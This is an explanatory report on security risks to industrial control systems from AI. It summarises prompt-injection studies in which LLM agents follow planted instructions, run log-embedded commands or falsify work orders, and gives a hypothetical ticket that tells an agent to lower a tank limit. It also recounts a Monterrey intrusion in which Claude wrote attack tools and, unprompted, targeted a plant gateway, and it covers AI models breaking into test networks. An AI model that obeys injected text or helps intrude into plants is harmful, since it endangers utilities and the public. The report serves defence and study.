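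CISA says a parts list needs the same minimum contents for AI as for other software, though a G7 working group has discussed additions for AI. A record of where a model came from would help a utility trace a problem after someone discovers it, but would not describe how the model behaves. An attacker needs control over a model's training or its finished file to plant a backdoor, so the threat comes mainly from suppliers and from intruders who have broken into suppliers' systems.

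### Instructions hidden in logs and tickets

An attacker can mislead a language-model agent without controlling its training or the plant's sensors. In prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into text that the model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. This works because the model receives its user's instructions and the material it is processing together as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart.

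Suppose an agent at the water utility reads maintenance tickets and is allowed to change set points. An attacker submits a ticket about a noisy pump, adding that engineering has approved a lower limit for the tank and that the agent should now apply it. An experienced operator would probably phone engineering, but the agent might make the change, even though the attacker never entered the control network. Even an agent without permission to change set points could pass the false claim on to an operator.

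*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published test to operational technology (OT). It used a simulated nuclear control room in which five agents, all using the same language model, filled the posts of an operating crew. The attacker could send up to ten messages per session and received a short report on the effect of each one. The attacker could pose as, for example, a regulator, a manager or a vendor with a safety advisory. The attack succeeded if the plant lost any of six critical safety functions.

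The team replayed 149 recorded sessions against four models, and between 8.7 and 12.1 per cent of the attacks succeeded. Two of the models had also faced an attacker who wrote new messages in response to events. In those sessions, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini lost a safety function 23.7 per cent of the time and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 37.5 per cent of the time, so recorded attacks probably understate what a live attacker could do.

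Fifty of the 149 attacks defeated at least one of the four models, but none defeated all four, so requiring all of them to approve each action would have stopped every recorded attack. An attacker who knew about that rule might find messages that defeat all four.

Using a language model as a safeguard had mixed results. With ten other protections switched on and the plant running normally, adding an AI safety adviser cut the share of attacks that succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini from 20.8 to 1.4 per cent, but raised it for Claude Haiku from 33.3 to 43.1 per cent. The Claude adviser approved many of the requests from people posing as someone in authority. This was one configuration in a simplified text simulator, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere, but they are a good reason to test a safeguard together with the model it protects.

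Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, tested prompt injection against agents that write industrial documents, including work orders based on sensor logs and technicians' notes. Across 3,000 trials, the agents followed the injected instructions 65.1 per cent of the time. Instructions to falsify information worked most often, succeeding in 97 per cent of trials with work orders, perhaps because they look like ordinary corrections. The most resistant model, a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, followed 10.7 per cent of all injections but 45 per cent of those asking it to falsify something. The documents were synthetic, and three of the five models were small and followed more than 80 per cent of the injections.

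*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested what happens when an agent reads a system log and can run commands, which neither study above shows. The tests were set in cloud computing, where an outsider can often get text into a log just by causing an error. The logs contained planted commands disguised as repair instructions, and the test system intercepted any command before it ran. The table shows how often each agent tried to run the planted command word for word.

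| Model | Developer's country | Told it could fix problems | Told only to report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | US | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | US | 53.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | US | 52.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | China | 33.1% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 | France | 15.6% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | 11.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | US | 0% | 0% |

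Telling the agent not to carry out repairs nearly eliminated the problem for every model except Llama. Removing the agent's ability to run commands would be safer, since it would not depend on the model following instructions. Microsoft's commercial filter for prompt injection caught only one of the 32 planted texts, and Google's caught none. Llama also tried to run dangerous commands in 44 per cent of trials with harmless logs, so it would be a poor choice for this job even without an attacker.

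The results do not transfer directly to a control room. Alarm messages in a plant often come from a fixed list that engineers wrote, so an outsider has few ways to add text. Tickets, emails and vendor manuals are easier to influence. None of the three studies involved a working plant, and there is no good estimate yet of how often such an attack would succeed in one.

### The dispute over foreign-made models

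On 20 November 2026, two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Anyone can download, run and modify these models because their developers publish the weights. The report, from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China, warns about dependence and security risks.

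The argument about dependence relies on two precedents. American phone companies bought cheap network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Drones from the Chinese company DJI became common among operators of power grids, water systems and pipelines. The chairs argue that AI models are even harder to trace, because a developer can adapt and rename one and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. A utility could then have a Chinese model inside a pump monitor without knowing it. The accompanying press release, the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), describes this dependence as addiction in its title.

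The investigation looked closely at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that they used Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding and inventory. None of these companies runs a power grid or a waterworks, so their experience is weak evidence of how common Chinese models are in operational technology (OT).

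The committees also find that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. That is plausible, because backdoors are hard to find, but it is equally true of any model whose training the buyer did not control. Proving tampering would require finding a trigger that reliably produces harmful behaviour, along with evidence that somebody planted it. If the model's weights are open, other researchers could test the trigger themselves.

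In a September advisory, the NSA (2026), CISA and the FBI made a different accusation, that Chinese companies had used distillation to copy the abilities of American models without permission. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. If true, this explains how the companies caught up so cheaply, but it is not evidence that they hid anything harmful in their models' weights.

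The prompt-injection tests do not support judging a model's security by its country of origin. In Shah's test, the American model Llama ran planted commands about seven times as often as the Chinese model Kimi. In the simulated control room, a Chinese Qwen model and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini each lost a safety function in 11.4 per cent of the replayed sessions. However, these tests measured resistance to outsiders' messages and would not have revealed a backdoor.

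Open weights also reduce some supply-chain risks. A utility can run a downloaded Chinese model without an internet connection, so its data stays on site and the developer cannot change the model remotely. An American model in a vendor's cloud offers neither protection. CISA's guidance, which agencies from six other countries co-signed, warns that suppliers based abroad may have to follow their own governments' orders. A German or Australian utility could reasonably apply that warning to American companies.

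Dependence on a model supplier is a bigger concern for OT than for a food-delivery app because plant equipment stays in service for so long. The House Homeland Security Committee cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A utility could keep using a model it had already downloaded, but it might lose access to later versions. It would then need its own staff or another supplier to retrain or replace the model as the plant changed.

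## What do the documented incidents in control systems show?

The attackers who stopped pumps, heating and power lines used stolen passwords, equipment exposed to the internet, and conventional malware. In the best-known cases, investigators have not reported that a machine-learning component let the attackers in or failed under attack. Poisoned models and injected instructions have so far appeared mostly in experiments.

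### Stuxnet and the Ukrainian blackouts

In 2010, researchers discovered Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged industrial equipment. It had reached Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, probably on a USB stick, since the control network had no internet connection. It changed the speed of the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, while showing operators recordings of normal readings. International inspectors' records suggest that Iran took about 1,000 centrifuges out of service in the winter of 2009–10, though Stuxnet may not have caused all of those losses. The *New York Times* reported in 2012, citing unnamed officials, that the United States and Israel had built the program. Neither government has officially acknowledged it.

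On 23 December 2015, intruders switched off about 30 substations belonging to three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut power to about 225,000 customers. They had entered the office networks months earlier through infected email attachments, then stolen passwords that let them into the control systems. Some operators watched the intruders move the cursor across their screens and open breakers. The intruders also disabled the equipment that connected control centres to substations, so crews drove out and closed the breakers by hand. Power returned within about six hours, but the control centres were still not fully working two months later.

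Almost a year after that, on 17 December 2016, a transmission substation near Kyiv that supplied about a fifth of the city's demand lost power for a little over an hour. This time a program called Industroyer sent the breaker commands itself. It followed instructions that programmers had written in advance, so it was not AI. Dragos, an industrial security company, later argued that Industroyer was also meant to disable protective relays so that equipment would be damaged when operators restored the power, though this did not happen.

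The evidence about who caused the two blackouts in Ukraine is fairly strong. In 2020 US prosecutors charged six named officers of Russian military intelligence over them and several other attacks. Russia denies involvement, and none of the six has stood trial.

### Triton and the safety system

In the Triton case in 2017, intruders reached a Saudi petrochemical plant's safety instrumented system, a separate set of shutdown controllers, and tried to install their own code on it. Some of the controllers detected a fault and shut the process down, as designed. The owner investigated and found the intrusion.

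Triton counts as an attack because it stopped production. It was also a near miss, because the intruders probably caused the shutdown by mistake. If their code had run without a fault, they could have disabled the safety system and waited. An accident would still have required the process to go outside its safe limits, either by chance or through a second attack on the main controls. Nobody has established whether the intruders intended to cause an accident.

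The August shutdown was the plant's second. According to later press accounts, engineers had blamed the first, in June, on a mechanical fault. The security company FireEye traced some of the work behind the attack to a government research institute in Moscow, partly through an internet address registered to the institute. The US Treasury sanctioned the institute in 2020, and US prosecutors published charges against one of its employees in 2022.

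### Aliquippa, Lviv and a Norwegian dam

Other attackers needed much less skill. In November 2023 a screen at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, began to show an anti-Israel message. The station's PLC, which regulated water pressure for two nearby townships, came from an Israeli manufacturer. Staff switched to manual control and customers kept their water. According to the security company Securonix, the wider campaign affected at least 75 devices in American and Israeli water utilities, all of which still had their default passwords. US agencies linked the attackers, who called themselves CyberAv3ngers, to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and the Treasury sanctioned six IRGC officials.

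An attack in January 2024 left more than 600 apartment buildings in Lviv, Ukraine, without heating for almost two days in freezing weather. The attackers had probably entered through a vulnerable router nine months earlier. They made the heating company's controllers report wrong measurements, and the system then sent cold water to the radiators. This is the closest of these cases to false data injection, although the attackers did not have to evade a detector. Dragos found connections to internet addresses in Moscow but did not attribute the attack to a government.

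The control panel for the dam at Lake Risevatnet in Bremanger, Norway, was reachable over the internet and had a weak password. On 7 April 2025 someone used the panel to open a valve fully. For about four hours, an extra 497 litres of water flowed out every second, roughly 7 million litres in total. The riverbed could carry about 20,000 litres per second, so nobody was in danger. Norway's security police blamed pro-Russian hackers that August. The public evidence includes a video of the control panel that a pro-Russian group posted on Telegram.

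### Polish energy sites, December 2025

On 29 December 2025 attackers struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a power station that also heats the homes of almost half a million people. CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, found that the attackers had entered the farms through internet-facing network devices that did not require a second login step. They then damaged the controllers that connected each farm to the grid operator. The operator lost remote contact with the farms, but they kept generating electricity. At the power station, security software stopped a data-wiping program before it could do much harm, so no customer lost heat or power.

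The attribution is disputed, even though investigators had the malicious software to study. CERT Polska linked the attack to a group associated with Russia's domestic security service, the FSB. Two companies, ESET and Dragos, instead suspected with moderate confidence the Russian military intelligence group behind the Ukrainian blackouts.

### Oldsmar, where there may have been no attacker

In February 2021 the local sheriff announced that a hacker had tried to poison the water in Oldsmar, a Florida city of about 15,000 people. An operator had seen the cursor move and the set point for sodium hydroxide, which controls acidity, rise from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. The operator changed it back at once. Even without that correction, the water would have taken at least a day to reach customers and passed sensors on the way.

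Two years later the former city manager called the incident a "non-event" and suggested that an employee had probably caused it by mistake. The FBI said it could not confirm that anybody had broken in. Many reports on water system risks still cite Oldsmar as an attack. Either way, the operator's quick correction is useful evidence about human supervision, but the incident should not count as evidence of what attackers can do.

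### What stopped working in July 2026

The largest publicly known campaign against water systems came five months into the war between the United States and Iran. EPA (2026), the US environmental agency, had warned on 7 April that Iranian-affiliated attackers were exploiting, and sometimes disrupting, control equipment at water and wastewater systems. According to a 22 July advisory reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Iranian hackers had also altered the logic in some PLCs so that a system could become unsafe without alerting anyone.

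On 27 July, an operator in Braham, Minnesota, found that the pump at the city's treatment plant had stopped. According to *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026), the city asked its 1,700 residents to save water while it drew on a tank. Maple Plain, another Minnesota city, briefly declared a state of emergency. In Clayton County, Georgia, a pump station failed in the middle of the night.

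The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) explains that the attackers reached PLCs over the internet, then changed their passwords and network addresses. SCADA software connects to each controller at a known address, so it lost contact with them when the addresses changed. The new passwords locked out the utilities' staff.

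The effect depended on each PLC's job. After an attack like this, the PLC at the hilltop tank might still start the pump at 3 metres and stop it at 5, and the operators would lose only their view of the level. A station that relies on commands from the control room could stop altogether. According to the FBI, the effect also depended on the controller's model and the staff's ability to switch to manual operation. At least one organisation found differences in the PLC programs at several of its sites, which is a worse problem than a lockout.

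Utilities reported both flooding and loss of pressure to the FBI. Pressure normally keeps groundwater out of cracked pipes, so untreated water can seep in when it drops. Clayton County's water authority therefore told its customers to boil their water. Straight Arrow's *12 states, 100 towns* puts their number at nearly 300,000. Service returned within hours, and the authority lifted the notice after testing the water, The Record reports.

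CISA later announced that attackers had targeted more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems during July, usually through PLCs connected directly to a cellular modem. According to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*, this was the first federal figure for the campaign, and reports had come from at least 12 states. CISA (2026) said in an earlier alert that the targets included utilities of all sizes. Some modems were missing from utilities' records because vendors or contractors had installed them, so even a well-run utility could have an exposed controller without knowing it.

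Readers can easily mistake the figure of 100 for a count of outages. Minnesota's state IT agency counted more than 30 affected communities, but told Fortune (2026) that "impacted" meant investigators had confirmed malicious activity, not that customers had lost service. ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026) quotes a statement from Michigan's police that all the state's systems had continued to operate safely, but McLaughlin mentions outages there. Both could be right if a controller went offline but the water kept flowing.

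Musheno (2026), in *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*, charted the attacks for the Washington think tank CSIS, using press reports and its own analysis. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) lists 36 attacks in Minnesota, nine in Michigan, three in Georgia, two in New Jersey and one in each of five other states. CSIS rated the pump station shutdown in Georgia as medium severity and all the others lower.

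Small Wars Journal suggests that the attackers chose Minnesota for political reasons, because the state was prominent in that year's elections and President Trump often blamed its Democratic government for its problems. More mundane explanations are also possible. The FBI noticed that several victims had similar network setups from outside suppliers, so an attacker who found one weak installation could repeat the method at the supplier's other customers. Minnesota has also required its cities to report cyber incidents to the state since December 2024, so attacks there are more likely to be counted.

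### How well manual operation held

Braham's crew took manual control of the pump and restored the flow in a couple of hours. They could do this because someone noticed the fault on Monday morning, the tank held enough water to last until the flow returned, and the pump could still run without its computer.

The city then disconnected the plant from the internet. More than a week after the attack, its two public works employees were still running the plant by hand, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). Remote control had let this very small staff run the system. Without it, they had to be inside the building to make any change to the treatment, so they had to spend more of their time there.

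CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* credits manual overrides and backup water with preventing severe effects such as flooding or contamination. This slightly overstates their success, since utilities reported some flooding to the FBI. But there is no public report of anyone drinking contaminated water, which fits the record of earlier attacks that Mattos and colleagues collected.

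The July attacks were also a fairly easy test of manual operation. The attackers locked the staff out, which made the problem obvious, and most of the disruptions were small and short. If an attacker altered a program but left the displays looking normal, staff would have no reason to take over. A chemical process that needs constant adjustment would be harder to run by hand than a pump, and a larger utility would need people at many stations at once.

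### Who was behind the July attacks?

Most experts suspect Iran of the July attacks, but the US government does not appear to have formally attributed them as of early December 2026. The FBI's notice of 30 July did not name an attacker. A day later, several US officials said intelligence agencies had judged that Iran was likely responsible but had not reached a definite conclusion, according to another report by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

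Much of the public evidence for Iranian responsibility is the activity's similarity to earlier attacks. Iranian groups had attacked water systems before, the April advisory blamed Iranian-affiliated actors for a campaign against the same kind of equipment, and the two countries were at war. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official, told PBS it would be a shock if Iran were not responsible. One anonymous expert told McLaughlin that intelligence linked the activity to the IRGC, though nobody has published that intelligence.

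Similarity is weaker evidence here than it was for Triton. Few groups could write code for a safety controller, whereas changing the password on an exposed PLC takes little skill. Another group could have copied the method from the public advisories.

CyberAv3ngers had not claimed the attacks when McLaughlin reported on 12 August, but it later did so on Telegram, saying "our intention in attacking Minnesota was only to warn" (quoted in Al Habtoor Research Centre's *Iran's Water Signal*). CSIS points out that Iranian groups habitually publicise their attacks and may exaggerate them, so the claim is only weak further evidence that the group was responsible. CSIS also doubts that Iran's leaders ordered the attacks, because the war had damaged the country's communications and middle-ranking officers may have been acting alone. Even a firm link to the IRGC would therefore not show who gave the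 order.

The US sanctions on Iranian hackers announced on 24 August did not settle the question. Greig (2026), in *US sanctions Iranian cyber actors as UK discloses power plant attack*, reports that the Treasury accused the men of break-ins and data theft since 2023, and of working for Iran's intelligence ministry, which is separate from the IRGC.

The most recent report goes further than the government has. Geller (2026), in *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities*, reported on 4 December that the hackers behind the earlier attacks on US water utilities had started a new campaign against water and energy companies in the United States and Britain. Geller's source, the security company Palo Alto Networks, identifies the group as CyberAv3ngers and says it has moved from defacing monitoring screens to sabotaging computers used for safety. If that is correct, the attackers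 are now targeting the kind of protection that the Triton intruders reached in 2017, and a successful attack could be far more dangerous than a lockout.

### The British power plant

On 22 August 2026, *The Telegraph* reported that hackers linked to the Iranian regime had shut down a small British power plant for four days in July. The energy department confirmed an incident at "a small-scale energy generator" and said the wider energy system was never at risk, according to The Irish Times (2026). Its statement did not give the length of the shutdown or name an attacker, and The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* also notes that the government has not formally attributed the incident.

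The National Cyber Security Centre had apparently received no reports of outages from regulated power station operators. A small generator may fall outside those rules, which could explain the lack of reports. Officials refused to name the site, but City AM's *Iranian hackers behind UK energy plant attack* reports that it does not count as critical infrastructure.

Cyber Security News (2026) describes the plant as a gas-fired station of about 15 megawatts (MW) that runs when demand is high. Britain can use more than 45,000 MW on a winter evening, about 3,000 times the plant's capacity. The plant's loss would be hard to notice on the grid, and no customer lost power.

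How the attackers got in remains unclear. Some accounts describe a deceptive email and an engineer's infected computer, while others mention an unsecured PLC. Cyber Security News treats the first version as unverified, and it considers the attacker and the method unresolved, citing the security company ThreatMon. The reports of a four-day shutdown and an Iranian link rest mainly on *The Telegraph* and the *Financial Times*, whose sources the public cannot check. The incident itself is confirmed. Ministers briefed the heads of energy companies two days after the story appeared, according to Reuters' *UK briefs energy chiefs after Iran-linked cyber attack reports*.

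### The pattern

| Incident | Way in | Physical effect | Duration of the effect | Machine-learning component involved? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | Probably a USB stick | Damaged centrifuges | Months | None reported |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Infected emails, stolen passwords | 225,000 customers without power | Up to 6 hours | None reported |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Intrusion into the grid company's network | A fifth of Kyiv's demand cut off | Just over 1 hour | None reported |
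| Triton, 2017 | Plant network, then the safety controllers | Two emergency shutdowns | Not officially published | None reported |
| Oldsmar, 2021 (disputed) | Possibly remote access, possibly an employee's error | None | Set point wrong for minutes | None reported |
| Aliquippa, 2023 | Default password | Automatic pressure control lost, supply continued | No loss of water | None reported |
| Lviv, 2024 | Probably a vulnerable router | Over 600 buildings without heating | Almost 2 days | None reported |
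| Norwegian dam, 2025 | Weak password | Extra water released | About 4 hours | None reported |
| Poland, December 2025 | Internet-facing network devices | Remote contact with over 30 sites lost | No loss of power or heat | None reported |
| US water systems, July 2026 | PLCs exposed to the internet | Some pumps stopped, pressure loss, flooding | Hours in Braham and Clayton County | None reported |
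| British plant, July 2026 | Unconfirmed | One small generator stopped | Four days, according to the press | None reported |

Since 2023, most known routes into control systems have been weak passwords or exposed network equipment, which the owners could have fixed without new technology. The attacks of 2010 to 2017 generally took more preparation, but skilled groups have not necessarily disappeared. The Polish attackers damaged equipment at dozens of sites in one day, and might have caused an outage if they had chosen slightly different targets.

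Most of the effects lasted hours or a few days, because somebody noticed and could operate the equipment another way. The exception is Stuxnet, which also did the most to hide its activity, by replaying recorded readings and without machine learning. One case cannot prove that concealment makes damage last longer, but it supports the concern behind the research on deceiving detectors.

The last column provides little evidence about how safe learned components are, because few of these sites are likely to have had any. A town with two public works employees, for example, rarely runs an anomaly detector. The column also doesn't cover attackers' use of AI. The evidence for that comes from other cases, such as an intrusion in Monterrey, Mexico, and a 2026 warning about Siemens controllers.

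### What under-reporting does to the record

Many incidents become public late or not at all. The public learned of Triton after four months, and Dragos described the malware behind the Lviv outage after six. CSIS's *The Iranian Cyber Threat to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* recounts that Iranian hackers got into the systems of a small dam near New York City in 2013. US prosecutors did not bring charges until 2016. SecurityWeek's *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days* infers from the delay in the British case that the authorities wanted to keep it quiet. Any list of incidents is therefore likely to be missing recent ones.

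The July campaign gives a rough idea of how much is missing from the public record. CSIS's totals add up to 55 attacks in nine states, while CISA counted more than 100 systems. The two counts are not strictly comparable, since one utility may have several exposed systems and CISA included systems that were targeted but not disrupted. Still, the public list is only about half as long as the official count, even though the campaign took place during a war and was heavily covered. A single attack on a small utility in a quiet month would be much easier to miss.

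CISA's count also has gaps, because nobody has a full view of the sector. The United States has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems, while WaterISAC, the sector's organisation for sharing security information, has about 400 members. State officials told McLaughlin that they still lacked a clear view of local systems. Rob Lee, the head of Dragos, knew of victims in other industries that use the same equipment, but did not name them.

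Missing cases also distort the apparent mix of attacks, because some kinds are much more likely to be noticed than others. Suppose attackers break into 20 plants. At ten they lock out the operators, and eight of these incidents become public. At the other ten they only copy files or quietly alter a program, and one becomes public. The public record then contains eight times as many lockouts as quiet intrusions, although both were equally common.

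This may be why the record contains so many defaced screens and changed passwords. Volt Typhoon, a group that US officials link to China, has spent years hiding in American infrastructure, apparently to keep its access for a future conflict. Intrusions like these have no physical effect to report. Even a shutdown can be misinterpreted, as the first one at the Saudi plant was. An operator who replaces a faulty controller without examining it may also destroy the only evidence of an attack.

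Some reports also overstate incidents, so a longer list is not always more accurate. Attackers gain attention by exaggerating, security companies gain customers, and a frightening first report, such as the one about Oldsmar, reaches more people than its correction.

The "none reported" entries are especially uncertain for machine learning. Public notices usually describe how an intruder entered and which equipment stopped, but not whether a forecasting or monitoring product was also running. Owners may not know either, since vendors do not always disclose that a product contains a learned model. Investigators would need the model's inputs and outputs from the time of the incident to determine whether it had failed or been manipulated, and a small utility may never have stored them.

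## How much has AI changed what attackers can do?

In the best-documented case of an attacker using AI against a control system, in Monterrey, Mexico, the attacker never reached the pumps. In laboratory tests later in 2026, AI models did reach industrial equipment and move it, but mostly in networks that nobody was defending.

### Monterrey, January 2026

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified intruder broke into nine Mexican government bodies and copied large amounts of data, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). One victim was the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility. The security company Gambit recovered the intruder's files in late February. The industrial security company Dragos then helped analyse the utility's case, using more than 350 files, most of which were attack scripts that an AI model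 had written.

According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker divided the work between two commercial products. Anthropic's Claude planned the intrusion, wrote the tools, and fixed them when they failed. OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen data and wrote up the results in Spanish. The main program Claude wrote was 17,000 lines long and used only techniques that were already public. Dragos estimates that building such tools would traditionally take days or weeks, but here it took hours.

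The attacker had been looking for data to steal and showed no real knowledge of OT. After breaking into the utility's office network in January, the attacker asked Claude to survey it. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, software that passes data between the plant and the office and lets staff monitor and control equipment through a web page. Nobody had told the model to look for one. It identified the gateway as a possible route into the plant, rated it a valuable target, and tried many likely passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got into the OT network any other way.

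The model's survey gave the attacker a new target as well as speed. An intruder who might have copied the customer records and left instead tried to enter the plant. It is hard to know how much of this was due to AI, since an experienced human hacker might also have noticed the gateway. Dragos believes that mapping a network by hand takes considerably longer, but it had no comparable human intrusion to measure against. Because the attacker failed to get in, the case also doesn't show whether Claude could have helped do damage from inside.

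Dragos concludes that current models "do not provide novel ICS or OT-specific capabilities" but do make OT more visible to intruders already in the office network. The company sells the kind of network monitoring it recommends in response, though its conclusion is less alarming than a security vendor's might have been.

### The warning about Siemens controllers

*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, published on 19 August 2026 by five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA), describes a more direct use of AI. Unnamed attackers were using AI to write scripts against a widely used family of Siemens controllers at sites in the United States. The scripts were disguised as ordinary monitoring tools and relied on public information and known weaknesses. The attackers looked for poorly protected controllers exposed to the internet. Their main targets were in manufacturing,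 energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings, and the targeted models included some built for safety functions.

The agencies call this "an active threat", but they interpret the activity as reconnaissance, testing, or groundwork for later disruption. The attackers read data from controllers and in some cases changed it. The advisory lists serious possible consequences, including injuries and damaged equipment, but reports no stopped process and does not give the number of sites the attackers reached.

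It also does not identify the attackers, as Greig (2026) points out in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*. Iran is an obvious suspect, because US agencies had said in July that Iran-affiliated hackers were targeting controllers from several manufacturers, including Siemens. But scripts that an AI model assembles from public code probably show fewer of the personal habits that help investigators recognise a programmer, so the code may be weak evidence of who was responsible.

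The advisory says that AI "dramatically" reduces the expertise and time needed to attack a control system, but gives no measurement. It also doesn't explain how the agencies know that AI wrote the scripts. The agencies may have classified evidence, but until they publish some of it, outsiders can examine the failed attempt in Monterrey in much more detail than this larger campaign.

### Two companies' tests

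Booz Allen, an American consulting company, gave AI models eight attack scenarios in an isolated industrial laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective. They found their way around unfamiliar industrial systems, changed their approach when blocked, and moved physical equipment. They took just over 16 minutes to get from a compromised point at the edge of the network to the control network. *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes* (Daws, 2026) includes the manipulation of equipment in those 16 minutes. On either account, a utility whose staff check the screens each morning could discover such an attack hours too late.

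The models succeeded in all eight scenarios, but eight is too few to show that they would nearly always succeed. With a true success rate of 69 per cent, they would still have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in all eight (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). Moving equipment is also easier than causing serious harm. One command starts the pump that fills the hilltop tank, but to make the tank overflow, an attacker would have to keep the pump running, perhaps for hours, without anyone noticing the water level.

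Frenos, a company that sells simulated attacks to help OT owners find weaknesses in their systems, tested planning instead. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten models. In 2,520 of them, Frenos gave the model an objective and information about the possible target, and the model had to construct a complete attack plan.

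Three of the ten models succeeded in roughly 90 per cent of attempts. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9 to 31.9 per cent. The best foreign open-weight model reached 36.2 per cent and the best American one 5.2 per cent. If Frenos divided the 2,520 attempts equally, each model had 252. Chance would then rarely shift a score by more than about six percentage points, which is too little to explain the gap between 90 and 18 per cent. One possible cause is that some models refused to help, but nobody else can check this because Frenos did not name the models.

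These results are hard to apply to a real attack because an intruder would first have to collect the information that Frenos supplied. A plan that looks complete on paper may also fail at the plant, as some researchers' attacks on the Singapore water testbed did. But Frenos used fairly simple software to guide the models, and its co-founder Harry Thomas says better software could have improved their scores.

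Both companies benefit if utilities are worried. Booz Allen's *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 500 completed OT security assessments, and Frenos sells tests for the weaknesses its study describes. The results may still be correct, but an independent team would need the models' names and the full set-up to repeat either test.

A smaller experiment by the security company Forescout went less smoothly. Its researchers used Claude to adapt a known attack from one PLC model to another by the same manufacturer. The work took hours, cost hundreds of dollars, and ended by disabling the controller, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars*. That would be a failure for an attacker who wanted to control a pump without being noticed, but it might be enough for one who only wanted to stop the pump.

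### Tests by a public body

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that evaluates advanced models and has no security products to sell. It tests them on cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model tries to complete a whole attack. One range, Cooling Tower, focuses on OT, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The other two ranges in the table simulate company networks.

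| Range | Model | Runs solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones: small, weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower: industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
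| Zero Energy: better-secured company network | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the early version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the IT sections of Cooling Tower, so its failure showed little about its ability to attack OT. A later version completed the whole range, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Both ranges gave the model a foothold inside the network and had no defenders.

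AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task models could complete with an 80 per cent success rate had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is almost a sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend. The estimate covers short, self-contained IT security tasks, only six of which would take an expert eight hours or more.

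The newest result is from 1 December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). At that price, trying a hundred networks would cost $5,000, so an attacker could afford to fail in most of them. Zero Energy is an office network, which is also where the intruders in Monterrey and in the Ukrainian blackout of 2015 started.

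AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so a member of the public should not get the same help. Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching and that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

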